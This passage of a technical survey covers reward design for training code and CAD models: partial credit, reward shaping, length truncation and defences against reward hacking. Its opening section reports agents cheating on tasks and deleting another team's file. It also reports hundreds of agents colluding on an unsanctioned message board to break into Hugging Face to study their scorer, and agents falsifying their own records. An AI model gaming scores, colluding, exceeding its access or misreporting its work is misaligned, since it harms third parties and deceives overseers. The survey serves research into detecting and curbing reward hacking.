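On at least one independent test, the best models now rarely cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

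Google's own models differ in how much they cheat, which suggests that cheating isn't an inevitable result of training capable agents, though the tracker doesn't show which training choices matter. The tracker's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

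Any measured rate of cheating depends on how much of it is detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review agents' reasoning and actions. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

A low average is also a poor guide to what agents do when a task can't be solved honestly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a general way to get a passing score.

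METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents launched the attack mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. They could already produce passing answers illegitimately, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. This happened during an evaluation, but the same two conditions, an unsolvable task and a scorer that agents have reason to study, can easily occur in training.

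### Which defences hold up

Repairing the scorer works best when a developer knows exactly what is wrong, as with the SVG canvas, and automated repairs are less reliable. In *Auditing Reward Hackability*, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to close gaps also rejected the reference fix, so adding them unchecked would have made correct solutions fail. Running each new test on the reference fix is an easy way to catch this problem. Searches for exploits need the same check. In three of the 14 tasks where an attacking model appeared to have found an exploit, only the correct fix had passed.

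Fixing known exploits does nothing about those that nobody has noticed. The fix may also come too late, since *Countdown-Code* found that hacking carried over to a different set of problems. Rejecting individual cheats isn't enough either. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they could see.

Hidden tests remove the incentive to write a program that handles only the visible cases, but they are less useful for detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduced a coding environment where cheating is easy and compared hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little. This is probably because honest mistakes fail hidden tests too.

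There is also limited evidence that better tests improve the trained policy. In Zhang's experiment with small models, described earlier, stronger tests barely changed scores on new problems. Much stronger agents can also try to defeat a hidden check. The agents METR studied imagined such a check and researched how to alter their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Hidden tests therefore need a scorer and logs that the agent can't access.

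Requiring several scores to agree helps only if they fail for different reasons. The SVG reward had separate scores for pixels, edges and content, but they all relied on the same rendering, so a tiny canvas could corrupt all of them at once. ConCAD's two main terms are more independent, because one is computed from the script and the other from the solid. Together they gave an IoU of 0.734, compared with 0.654 and 0.700 when only one was used with the execution check. These results are encouraging but come from single runs. The terms are also added together, so a high score on one can still make up for a low score on the other. ReCAD is stricter because it uses the lower of an overlap score and an image score, but nobody has tested whether this reduces hacking.

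The SVG study's comparison of rewards can't show whether extra scores prevent a collapse. Structural similarity (SSIM), which isn't part of this reward either, rose from 78.4 to 88.25 with the pixel score alone and to 88.45 with all the scores combined. But these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a run that collapsed later could look as good as one that stayed stable.

Held-out metrics, which are not part of the reward, can reveal problems that the reward doesn't capture. In CADENA's experiment with GMS, for example, IoU showed that the shapes were getting worse while the rewarded score rose. The next table shows a less obvious warning in the SVG results. It compares the 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, on its usual test set and on three collections it never trained on. The reward includes neither SSIM nor LPIPS, which is a perceptual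 distance. Higher is better for SSIM, and lower is better for the other two metrics.

| Test images | Pixel error | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test set | 8.60 → 4.01 | 79.4 → 89.2 | 16.6 → 9.7 |
| Emoji | 6.39 → 4.93 | 81.9 → 73.9 | 24.1 → 21.1 |
| Fonts | 7.71 → 4.73 | 88.9 → 88.1 | 10.3 → 7.4 |
| Icons | 6.16 → 7.38 | 88.3 → 81.6 | 13.4 → 12.1 |

SSIM improved greatly on familiar images but fell on all three new collections, while LPIPS improved on all of them. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the drop on icons to thin lines, where a slight misalignment changes many pixels. They also write that every measure improved on emoji and fonts, but their own SSIM scores fell on both. The drop might mean that some of the gains were specific to the reward, or SSIM might behave oddly on simple graphics. A held-out metric can reveal a result that needs investigating, but someone still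 has to examine the drawings.

Held-out metrics can also mislead by leaving out failures. G-CSR covers only scripts that build a solid, so the untrained model that ConCAD started from scores 0.850 on the 2% of its scripts that work, higher than the 0.837 of a specialised system whose scripts work 98% of the time. To detect hacking more directly, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in coding tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on human inspection or model judges, both of which can be unreliable, but it counts only the planted exploits.

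## When does sparse feedback stop learning, and does partial credit help?

GRPO learns only from differences between the rewards in a group, so even a reward that no policy could exploit is useless while every rollout fails. How often that happens depends on the success rate. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all G rollouts in a group fail is

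(1 − p)^G

At a success rate p of 1%, the probability that every rollout in a group of size G fails, (1 − p)^G, is 92% for groups of 8 and 85% for groups of 16. A group in which every rollout succeeds is equally useless and has probability p^G. The share of groups with both outcomes is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
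| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

Larger groups help, but the group size G needed rises quickly as the success rate p falls. For half of all groups to contain a success, G has to be about 0.69 / p, which is 69 rollouts when p is 1% and about 690 when p is 0.1%.

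The average success rate over a training set can hide how many groups are useless because their rewards are all the same. If the policy solves every prompt half the time, practically every group of 16 is useful. If it solves half the prompts 2% of the time and the other half 98% of the time, the average is still 50%, but only 28% of groups are useful. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to solve competition problems in up to four attempts. With a binary reward, typically 60% to 70% of groups had no reward differences.

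A low success rate also slows learning from the groups that do contain a success. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is simply p, and its gradient is

∇p = p × E[∇log π(y | x), given that y succeeds]

If the average on the right stays about the same size, the gradient shrinks in proportion to p. A small step along the gradient raises p in proportion to the gradient's squared length, and therefore in proportion to p². Doubling the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% then takes ten times as many steps as doubling it from 1% to 2%. Real training differs in the details because optimisers rescale gradients and GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, but the success rate can easily look flat for hundreds of steps before it rises.

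### Adding reward without changing the goal

The obvious remedy is partial credit, which rewards output that meets only part of the task. For code, the natural choice is the pass rate, the fraction of tests a program passes. A binary reward gives 0 to four programs that pass 2, 3, 5 and 5 out of ten tests, but their pass rates differ, so the policy can learn from them.

Adding rewards to guide learning, called reward shaping, can change which behaviour is best. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that moves along a line towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per step. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point per round trip and can earn more by riding back and forth forever than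 by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point.

The solution is to take the bonus back when the bicycle retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

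F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3, so a round trip earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are best.

When γ is 1, the added rewards over a whole episode sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, this total is −Φ(start) whatever the policy does, so the ranking of policies can't change. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the rule is also necessary, because any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

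A pass-rate reward breaks the rule. When a model writes a program, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the episode ends with the finished program. The rule requires the potential to be the same for every finished program, but the pass rate adds more reward for some than for others. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy with the highest pass rate also solves the most problems.

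A potential that obeyed the rule would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, which gives each rollout a single total score. The added rewards would sum to −Φ(start) for every rollout in the group, and subtracting the group's mean would remove them. This kind of shaping helps only algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that it has the same effect as giving the learner better initial Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it can't benefit in this way.

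The incentive in the bicycle example can reappear in systems that make several attempts. In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) trained an agent to rewrite prompts for a coding model whose weights stay fixed. After each rewrite, the agent earns the pass rate of the resulting program, or −1 if it passes no tests and −2 if it fails to execute. The rewards add up over the episode, which ends early if a program passes every test. An agent whose programs pass 84% of the tests in each of ten rounds would collect 8.4, while one that solves the problem in the first round would collect 1. The trained agent still solved more problems than one that picked its rewrites at random, so it evidently didn't exploit this fully. Rewarding the agent only for increases in the pass rate would remove the incentive to delay.

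### When passing more tests means less progress

Even with a single attempt, the pass rate can favour the wrong approach. Suppose a policy has two ways to tackle a problem. The first always passes 84% of the tests and never passes them all. The second passes every test 30% of the time and only 20% of them otherwise. The first has an average pass rate of 0.84, and the second has

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

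Training on the pass rate favours the first approach, although only the second ever solves the problem. A binary reward gives the first approach 0 and the second 0.3 on average. The pass rate would favour the second approach only if it solved the problem more than 80% of the time.

Li and colleagues describe a program that passes 84% of its tests on a problem that asks for each cell of a matrix to be filled with the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. The program multiplies everything together and divides by each cell, which works until the numbers get so large that it runs out of time. Another program in the same group was closer to a correct solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The pass-rate reward made the slow approach more likely and the promising one less likely.

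### A controlled comparison

To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained policies that differed only in the reward. They used 3,521 Python programming problems from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench, and held back 403 for testing. Each of the 768 updates used 64 problems with 16 rollouts per problem. The experiments covered three models and two algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO uses the leave-one-out baseline described earlier and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

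| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass rate gave no reliable benefit over the binary reward. Pass@1 was nearly identical under the two rewards in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points lower with the pass rate in the other. Pass@16 was about two points lower with the pass rate in all four. That consistency suggests a real drop, but the four comparisons share the same test problems, and each difference is small enough to be chance. In the first comparison, for example, 15 test problems were solved only by the policy trained with the binary reward and 8 only by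 the one trained with the pass rate.

The pass rate sped up early training with GRPO, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit when complete solutions are scarce. The final policies had almost the same abilities. On the training problems, both solved 2,650, both failed 774, and they differed on only 97. So the pass rate didn't make a set of hard problems learnable that weren't learnable with the binary reward.

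Two refinements did no better. Weighting harder tests more heavily gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward afterwards gave 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as using the binary reward throughout.

### Why the denser signal didn't help

Among groups with any reward differences, 77.5% had at least three distinct pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups scored between 0 and 1. These results don't fit one possible explanation, that programs tend to pass or fail all the tests together, which would make the pass rate almost binary.

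Li and colleagues then checked whether the updates pointed towards correct programs. They took an early version of a policy trained on the pass rate and collected 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test, but for which the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 could write a correct solution. For each problem, they made one small update from the policy's own group and measured

Δ = log π_after(correct solution) − log π_before(correct solution)

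A positive Δ means the update made the correct solution more likely. The values clustered near zero, but Δ rose noticeably with either reward when the group also included a reworded version of the correct solution.

The near-zero result is informative, but the design of the second test partly explains the contrast with it, since training on a reworded solution will make the original more likely. The probe also tracks only one correct solution per problem, the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so it could miss an update that moves the policy towards a different correct program.

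The total was so small because updates from different programs partly cancelled out. In many of 20 randomly chosen groups, some programs' updates made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely. DeepSeek-R1 then sorted the failed programs into helpful and harmful ones to show how common such conflicts were. Helpful programs were close to the correct solution and needed only small fixes. Harmful programs used the wrong algorithm, were too slow, or fitted the tests without solving the problem.

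In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), the pass rate gave a positive advantage to at least one harmful program and a negative advantage to at least one helpful program. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of program, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

The 57.4% is near the top of the plausible range. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other instructions and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the figure ranged from 21.5% to 57.5% and never exceeded 27% with GPT-5.4. The standard is also lenient, because one program of each kind among 16 counts as a conflict. The share of problems on which a harmful program came out ahead was steadier, at 29% to 37%. So the pass rate often ranks programs badly, but it's less clear how much of the disappointing result this explains.

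The study covered short Python problems from programming competitions and used the same training settings for every reward. Its policies could already solve many of their training problems, but partial credit should matter most when successes are much rarer.

### Keeping partial credit small

One way to limit the damage is to make partial credit worth much less than a full solution. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.1 to a program that passes every test, −0.1 to one that passes none, and a tenth of the pass rate to everything in between. In the earlier example, the approach that always passes 84% of the tests now gets 0.084. The other approach has a higher average reward if it solves the problem more than 6% of the time, compared with 80% under the plain pass rate.

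The next table shows the GRPO advantages in a group of four programs, one of which is correct.

| Program | Binary | Pass rate | Small partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1.73 | 1.21 | 1.73 |
| Passes 84% | −0.58 | 0.77 | −0.48 |
| Passes 20% | −0.58 | −0.99 | −0.62 |
| Passes 20% | −0.58 | −0.99 | −0.62 |

The plain pass rate reinforces the program that passes 84% of the tests even though a correct one is available, while small partial credit doesn't. But if the correct program is replaced by a third one that passes 20%, the 84% program gets an advantage of 1.73 under both versions, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Small partial credit therefore helps avoid reinforcing an incorrect program only when the group contains a correct one. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that performance was stable when the maximum partial credit varied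 from 0.05 to 0.20. Performance dropped clearly when they set it to zero.

The main contribution is a way to generate better tests. A language model writes faulty programs, and the system keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then writes new inputs to expose the faults. A validator program removes inputs that break the problem's rules, and a final selection step favours tests that catch different mistakes. People who inspected the accepted tests found that about 10% were still invalid.

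Partial credit also helps protect against these bad tests. If one faulty test rejects a correct program, a binary reward scores it the same as a complete failure, while partial credit still ranks it above most wrong programs. Zhang and colleagues compared the two rewards while training the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B with groups of 8. The table shows scores on LiveCodeBench.

| Training tests | Binary | Small partial credit |
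|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| New tests | 67.84 | 68.39 |
| New tests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 |

Partial credit helped every time, and most when the validator was missing and the tests were presumably worst. But the gains were only 0.6 to 1.2 points, on a benchmark that probably had a few hundred problems in the period tested. Better tests raised the score more, by 2.4 points under the binary reward.

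This experiment also provides little evidence about extreme sparsity, because Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that the starting model solved in roughly 20% to 90% of attempts. Even at a 20% success rate, all 8 attempts in a group fail only 17% of the time. The small gain may therefore come mostly from tolerance of bad tests.

### Giving the hard tests more weight

Wang and colleagues instead argue that easy tests distort the pass rate, because most tests for a programming problem are easy and so dominate the score. They call this cardinality bias. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of programming problems, Qwen3-8B's programs passed each of more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time.

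This bias comes from large sets of similar tests that most programs pass and a few fail together. Failing such a set lowers a program's score far more than passing a single difficult test can raise it. A test that every program passes can't cause the bias, because it adds the same amount to every score and subtracting the mean removes it.

Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N_j + δ)

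where ρ_j is the share of the group's programs that pass the test. N_j is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate, so tests in a crowd share their weight. The exponential gives more weight to hard tests, by an amount that α controls, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

Suppose nine tests have a pass rate of 0.9 and a tenth has a pass rate of 0.1. Under the plain pass rate, the nine easy tests together are worth nine times as much as the hard one. With α set to 1 for illustration, N_j is about 9 for each easy test and 1 for the hard test. The hard test is then worth about 0.90, more than the nine easy tests combined, which are worth about 0.41.

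VeRPO adds this score to a binary reward for solving the problem. If the model makes several attempts, each attempt gets its own partial credit, while the binary reward applies to the whole sequence. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved after training and testing with up to four attempts.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.50 | 31.61 |
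| Plain pass rate only | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| VeRPO's partial credit only | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| Full VeRPO | 33.07 | 40.44 |

The plain pass rate did worse than the binary reward on both benchmarks, which fits the results from Li and colleagues. Full VeRPO outperformed both rewards, and the share of useless groups stayed below 25% for most of training. It beat standard GRPO by 8.83 points on Codeforces.

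Partial credit accounts for 5.8 points of that gain on Codeforces. VeRPO without partial credit still scored 3 points higher than standard GRPO, presumably because it also gives less reward for solutions that take more attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Across all six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the binary reward by an average of 3.12 points with several attempts, but by only 1.26 points with one. Li and colleagues tested single attempts, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With several attempts, part of VeRPO's benefit may come from judging each attempt separately, so that a poor first try doesn't get the same credit as the good one that followed. VeRPO's weights also change with the current policy, while the difficulty weights Li and colleagues tried were fixed in advance.

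### Rewarding individual tokens

Partial credit can also be assigned to each token in a program. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues, 2026) does this with PPO. A grammar checker flags tokens that break Python's syntax, and a linter, which looks for common mistakes and security problems, penalises the tokens responsible for each warning. In principle, this addresses the coarse credit assignment described earlier, in which one wrong line counts against the whole script.

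The method is less precise for correctness, which matters most. A failed unit test doesn't identify the faulty line, so the system gives every code token the same test reward, which adds no information about which tokens were right. This can also favour long programs, since a correct program with twice as many tokens may receive twice as much reward. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues list length bias among the unsolved problems.

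Training raised the pass@1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. On 80 robot-programming tasks, the number of programs that failed with a Python error fell from 77 to 11, and the number that completed the task rose from 0 to 14. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family completed 30 of these tasks, or 31 after training by another method. But none of the comparisons includes a policy trained with an ordinary binary reward, which might have done as well on MBPP, and Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues say that the effect of token-level rewards still needs testing. *FLARE*, which scores the steps of a coding agent, is better evidence for fine-grained rewards because it was compared with a reward based only on the test result.

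### Reaching the first success

Partial credit helps most on problems that the starting model almost never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DELTA that includes puzzles in a programming language they invented, which models couldn't have seen before. They based the language on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the program has to accept or reject the robot by reading and changing the tape.

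In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with 16 rollouts per puzzle and three reward schedules.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | The pass rate levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test |
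| Pass rate first, then binary | Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps, then the share rose to nearly 100% |

Neither reward worked alone. Training on the pass rate may have stalled because easy partial solutions earn credit. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct. But the first stage only had to make complete solutions common enough for the binary reward to reinforce. Each step used 768 programs, so at a success rate of 0.01% a complete solution would appear about once every 13 steps. The long plateau and sudden rise also fit the earlier calculation, in which progress is slowest when successes are rarest. Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for abrupt improvement after a long period without any.

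On another puzzle family, which the model could occasionally solve, 100 steps of pass-rate training made later progress faster and steadier. On a harder family, PREPEND, the same training raised the pass rate a little before it levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Partial credit helps only if some of the partly correct programs lead towards a complete one.

Easier puzzles can serve the same purpose as partial credit, but choosing them is difficult. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on the target family. Training on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete success, while training on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty led to no progress. Rewarding the pass rate avoids having to find a suitable family of related problems.

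The two-stage schedule made no difference for Li and colleagues. Their policies already found complete solutions to many problems, so they had enough successes to learn from with the binary reward from the start. Sun and colleagues saw something similar on a set of bouncing-ball simulation tasks, some of which the model could already solve. With the binary reward alone, the share of fully correct programs jumped to about 70% around step 200.

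The experiments suggest using the pass rate to get a policy started and then switching to the binary reward. But the evidence for the first stage is narrow, because it comes mainly from artificial puzzles that share one underlying strategy, and the published settings list a single random seed. In Li and colleagues' more varied training set, the pass rate gave no comparable breakthrough on the 774 problems that both policies failed.

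### Partial credit for CAD scripts that don't run

CAD rewards usually include partial credit already, because a rough shape earns some IoU. *CADENA*'s policy improved on all its test samples with IoU as the only reward. The reward is sparse when scripts fail to produce a valid solid, since a script that crashes on its last line scores the same as nonsense. Before any supervised training, 98% of the scripts from ConCAD's model were invalid. At that rate, every script in a group of four would fail 92% of the time.

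ConCAD's code-level term, the pattern-matching comparison with the reference script described earlier, can still provide a signal in such groups because it counts even if a script crashes. It covers eight kinds of design relation, and the score is the number of matching relations divided by the number in the reference:

R_con = Σ s_k / Σ n_k

Here n_k is the number of relations of type k in the reference, and s_k is the number that the generated script reproduces. If four crashed scripts match 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of the relations, their GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the script that most resembles the reference more likely. This reward requires a reference script, which most CAD collections lack.

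ConCAD's ablation appears to support the idea. Reinforcement learning raised IoU from 0.717 to 0.734 with this term and lowered it to 0.700 without it. Zhai and colleagues attribute the drop to sparse feedback from comparing solids.

That explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. After supervised training, only about 1% of scripts on the test set were invalid, so nearly every script had a measurable IoU. The invalid rate was probably higher during reinforcement learning, which used more random sampling and parts selected for their many design relations. But even if 20% of scripts had failed, all four in a group would have failed only 0.16% of the time.

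Results on Zero2CAD, a harder collection, also cast doubt on whether a reward term for crashing scripts helps. About 23% of scripts there were invalid after supervised training, so such a term should have had more opportunity to help. Training with the full reward improved the shapes, raising IoU from 0.443 to 0.507, but the invalid rate stayed at 23%.

Changing the weight of the code-level term gave uneven results on the original test set:

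| Weight of the code-level term | IoU | Invalid scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.705 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.734 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.721 | 2% |

The invalid rate goes up, down and up again as the weight increases, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the weight. The differences in IoU could be partly noise too. Each figure appears to come from one run of 800 updates with a 2-billion-parameter model. Training is also noisy with groups of 4 rollouts, because the standard error of a group's mean reward is half the standard deviation of the rewards, compared with a quarter for groups of 16.

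The code-level term may still help the policy build better shapes even when every script runs, because it directly rewards matching the proportions and features of the reference design. To test whether the term also relieves sparsity, a developer could start reinforcement learning from an earlier supervised checkpoint, when most scripts still crash, and compare runs with and without it. Zhai and colleagues started all their runs from the same fully trained checkpoint.

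## What should happen to outputs cut off at the length limit?

Training systems set a maximum output length because a model can otherwise keep writing indefinitely, and long outputs take a lot of compute to sample. When a rollout reaches the limit, the system stops it, often in the middle of a line, and the incomplete program usually fails to parse and gets no reward. This limit is separate from the time limits described earlier, which stop a finished program that runs for too long.

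An output cut off at the length limit gets zero reward, whether it was two lines away from a correct program or had repeated the same line for thousands of tokens. Training then makes both kinds of output less likely. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and collaborators, treats this as noise in the reward because it can penalize sound reasoning just for being long.

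Truncation can affect a large share of the training data. When He, Liu and colleagues started training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, around 40% of its first outputs hit the limit (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025).

### Finished or merely stopped

Older work on reinforcement learning distinguishes an episode that ends on its own from one that a timer stops. A walking robot's episode ends on its own when the robot falls over. If the timer runs out while the robot is still walking, it could have earned more reward by continuing.

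Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner should treat these cases differently. Let V(s) be the learner's estimate of the total reward still to come from state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the target for the previous state's value is

- r, if the episode ended
- r + γV(s′), if the timer stopped it

where γ is the discount factor. The second target gives the robot credit for what it would probably have earned. With this rule, a simulated one-legged robot that trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million.

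This rule is right only if the time limit is a convenience for training. If the limit is part of the task, nothing after it counts, and the policy needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues also trained the hopping robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, with the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gains distance but leads to a fall.

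If the same length limit will apply when people use the model, an unfinished program is a failure and should get a reward of zero. If the limit exists only to save computation during training, zero is the wrong reward for any rollout that would have succeeded with more room. The ideal reward would then be the rollout's estimated chance of success, but GRPO has no value model to estimate it. In practice, developers either give truncated outputs a low reward or leave them out of the update.

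### Three treatments

The simplest treatment is to give every truncated output a fixed reward, usually 0 or −1, and score finished outputs as usual.

Overlong filtering multiplies each output's advantage by a mask, which is 0 for a truncated output and 1 for a finished one. A truncated output then has no direct effect on the update, but it can still have an indirect effect if the baseline is the average reward of the whole group rather than of only the finished outputs.

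*DAPO*'s soft penalty starts before the limit and grows as the output approaches it. If L is the output's length, L_max the limit and B the width of the penalty zone, the system adds the following to the ordinary reward:

- 0, if L ≤ L_max − B
- (L_max − B − L) / B, if L is inside the zone
- −1, if the output is truncated

With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone of 4,096, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. The ordinary reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone, so it loses 0.5 and gets 0.5. A truncated output gets −2, compared with −1 for a short wrong answer.

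The next table shows the GRPO advantages for a group of four programs under each treatment. The two programs that finish end well before the penalty zone.

| Program | Fixed penalty | Filtering, whole-group baseline | Filtering, finished-only baseline | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes, correct | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Finishes, wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Truncated, nearly correct | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |
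| Truncated, stuck in a loop | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |

None of these treatments distinguishes the nearly correct program from the loop. Filtering leaves both unpenalized, while the soft penalty lowers the reward for both. But the soft penalty also discourages length gradually before the limit, because an output that finishes at 20,000 tokens scores lower than one that finishes at 17,000.

*DAPO* made overlong filtering popular. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Plain GRPO scored 30%, and overlong filtering raised this to 36%. A looser clipping limit then raised the score to 38%, and the soft penalty raised it to 41%. Further changes to the loss and the choice of prompts brought it to 50%.

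The gain from filtering is larger than the noise in the test. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, estimate that an AIME 2024 score averaged over 32 attempts, as these scores are, has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the 6 points from filtering are hard to attribute to chance in testing, while the 3 points from the soft penalty could be partly luck. These estimates don't account for variation between training runs.

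CAD-RL uses the same kind of filter. Niu and colleagues reason that a long CAD output isn't necessarily faulty, so penalizing length would add noise. As with the evaluator, they never ablate the filter alone, and they don't report the length limit or how many outputs reached it, so it's unclear whether the filter helped.

### What filtering teaches the policy

The main objection to filtering is that it removes the incentive to finish. If truncated outputs score zero, the expected reward is a product:

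J = P_fin × R_fin

Here P_fin is the probability that an output finishes, and R_fin is the average reward of finished outputs. A policy can therefore improve by finishing more often or by getting higher rewards when it does. He et al. made this point about GRPO in May 2025.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, show what filtering optimises instead. For a single prompt,

R_fin = Σ π(y) R(y) / P_fin

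where the sum covers only outputs y that finish. The quotient rule gives

∇R_fin = Σ ∇π(y) R(y) / P_fin − R_fin ∇P_fin / P_fin

Since P_fin is the sum of π(y) over the same outputs, ∇P_fin = Σ ∇π(y). Substituting this, and using ∇π = π ∇log π as before, gives

∇R_fin = E[ (R(y) − R_fin) ∇log π(y), given that y finishes ]

The right-hand side is the average filtered update when the baseline is the mean reward of finished outputs. This kind of filtering therefore maximises R_fin alone. The objective no longer includes P_fin, so the policy can improve its score by finishing less often.

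Suppose a policy can write short or long answers. Short answers always finish and are right 40% of the time. Long answers finish 30% of the time, and 80% of those that finish are right, so only 24% of all long attempts succeed. But counting only finished outputs makes long answers appear twice as good as short ones.

| Share of long answers | Truncated | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall accuracy |
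|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 35% | 49% | 32% |
| 90% | 63% | 69% | 26% |
| 100% | 70% | 80% | 24% |

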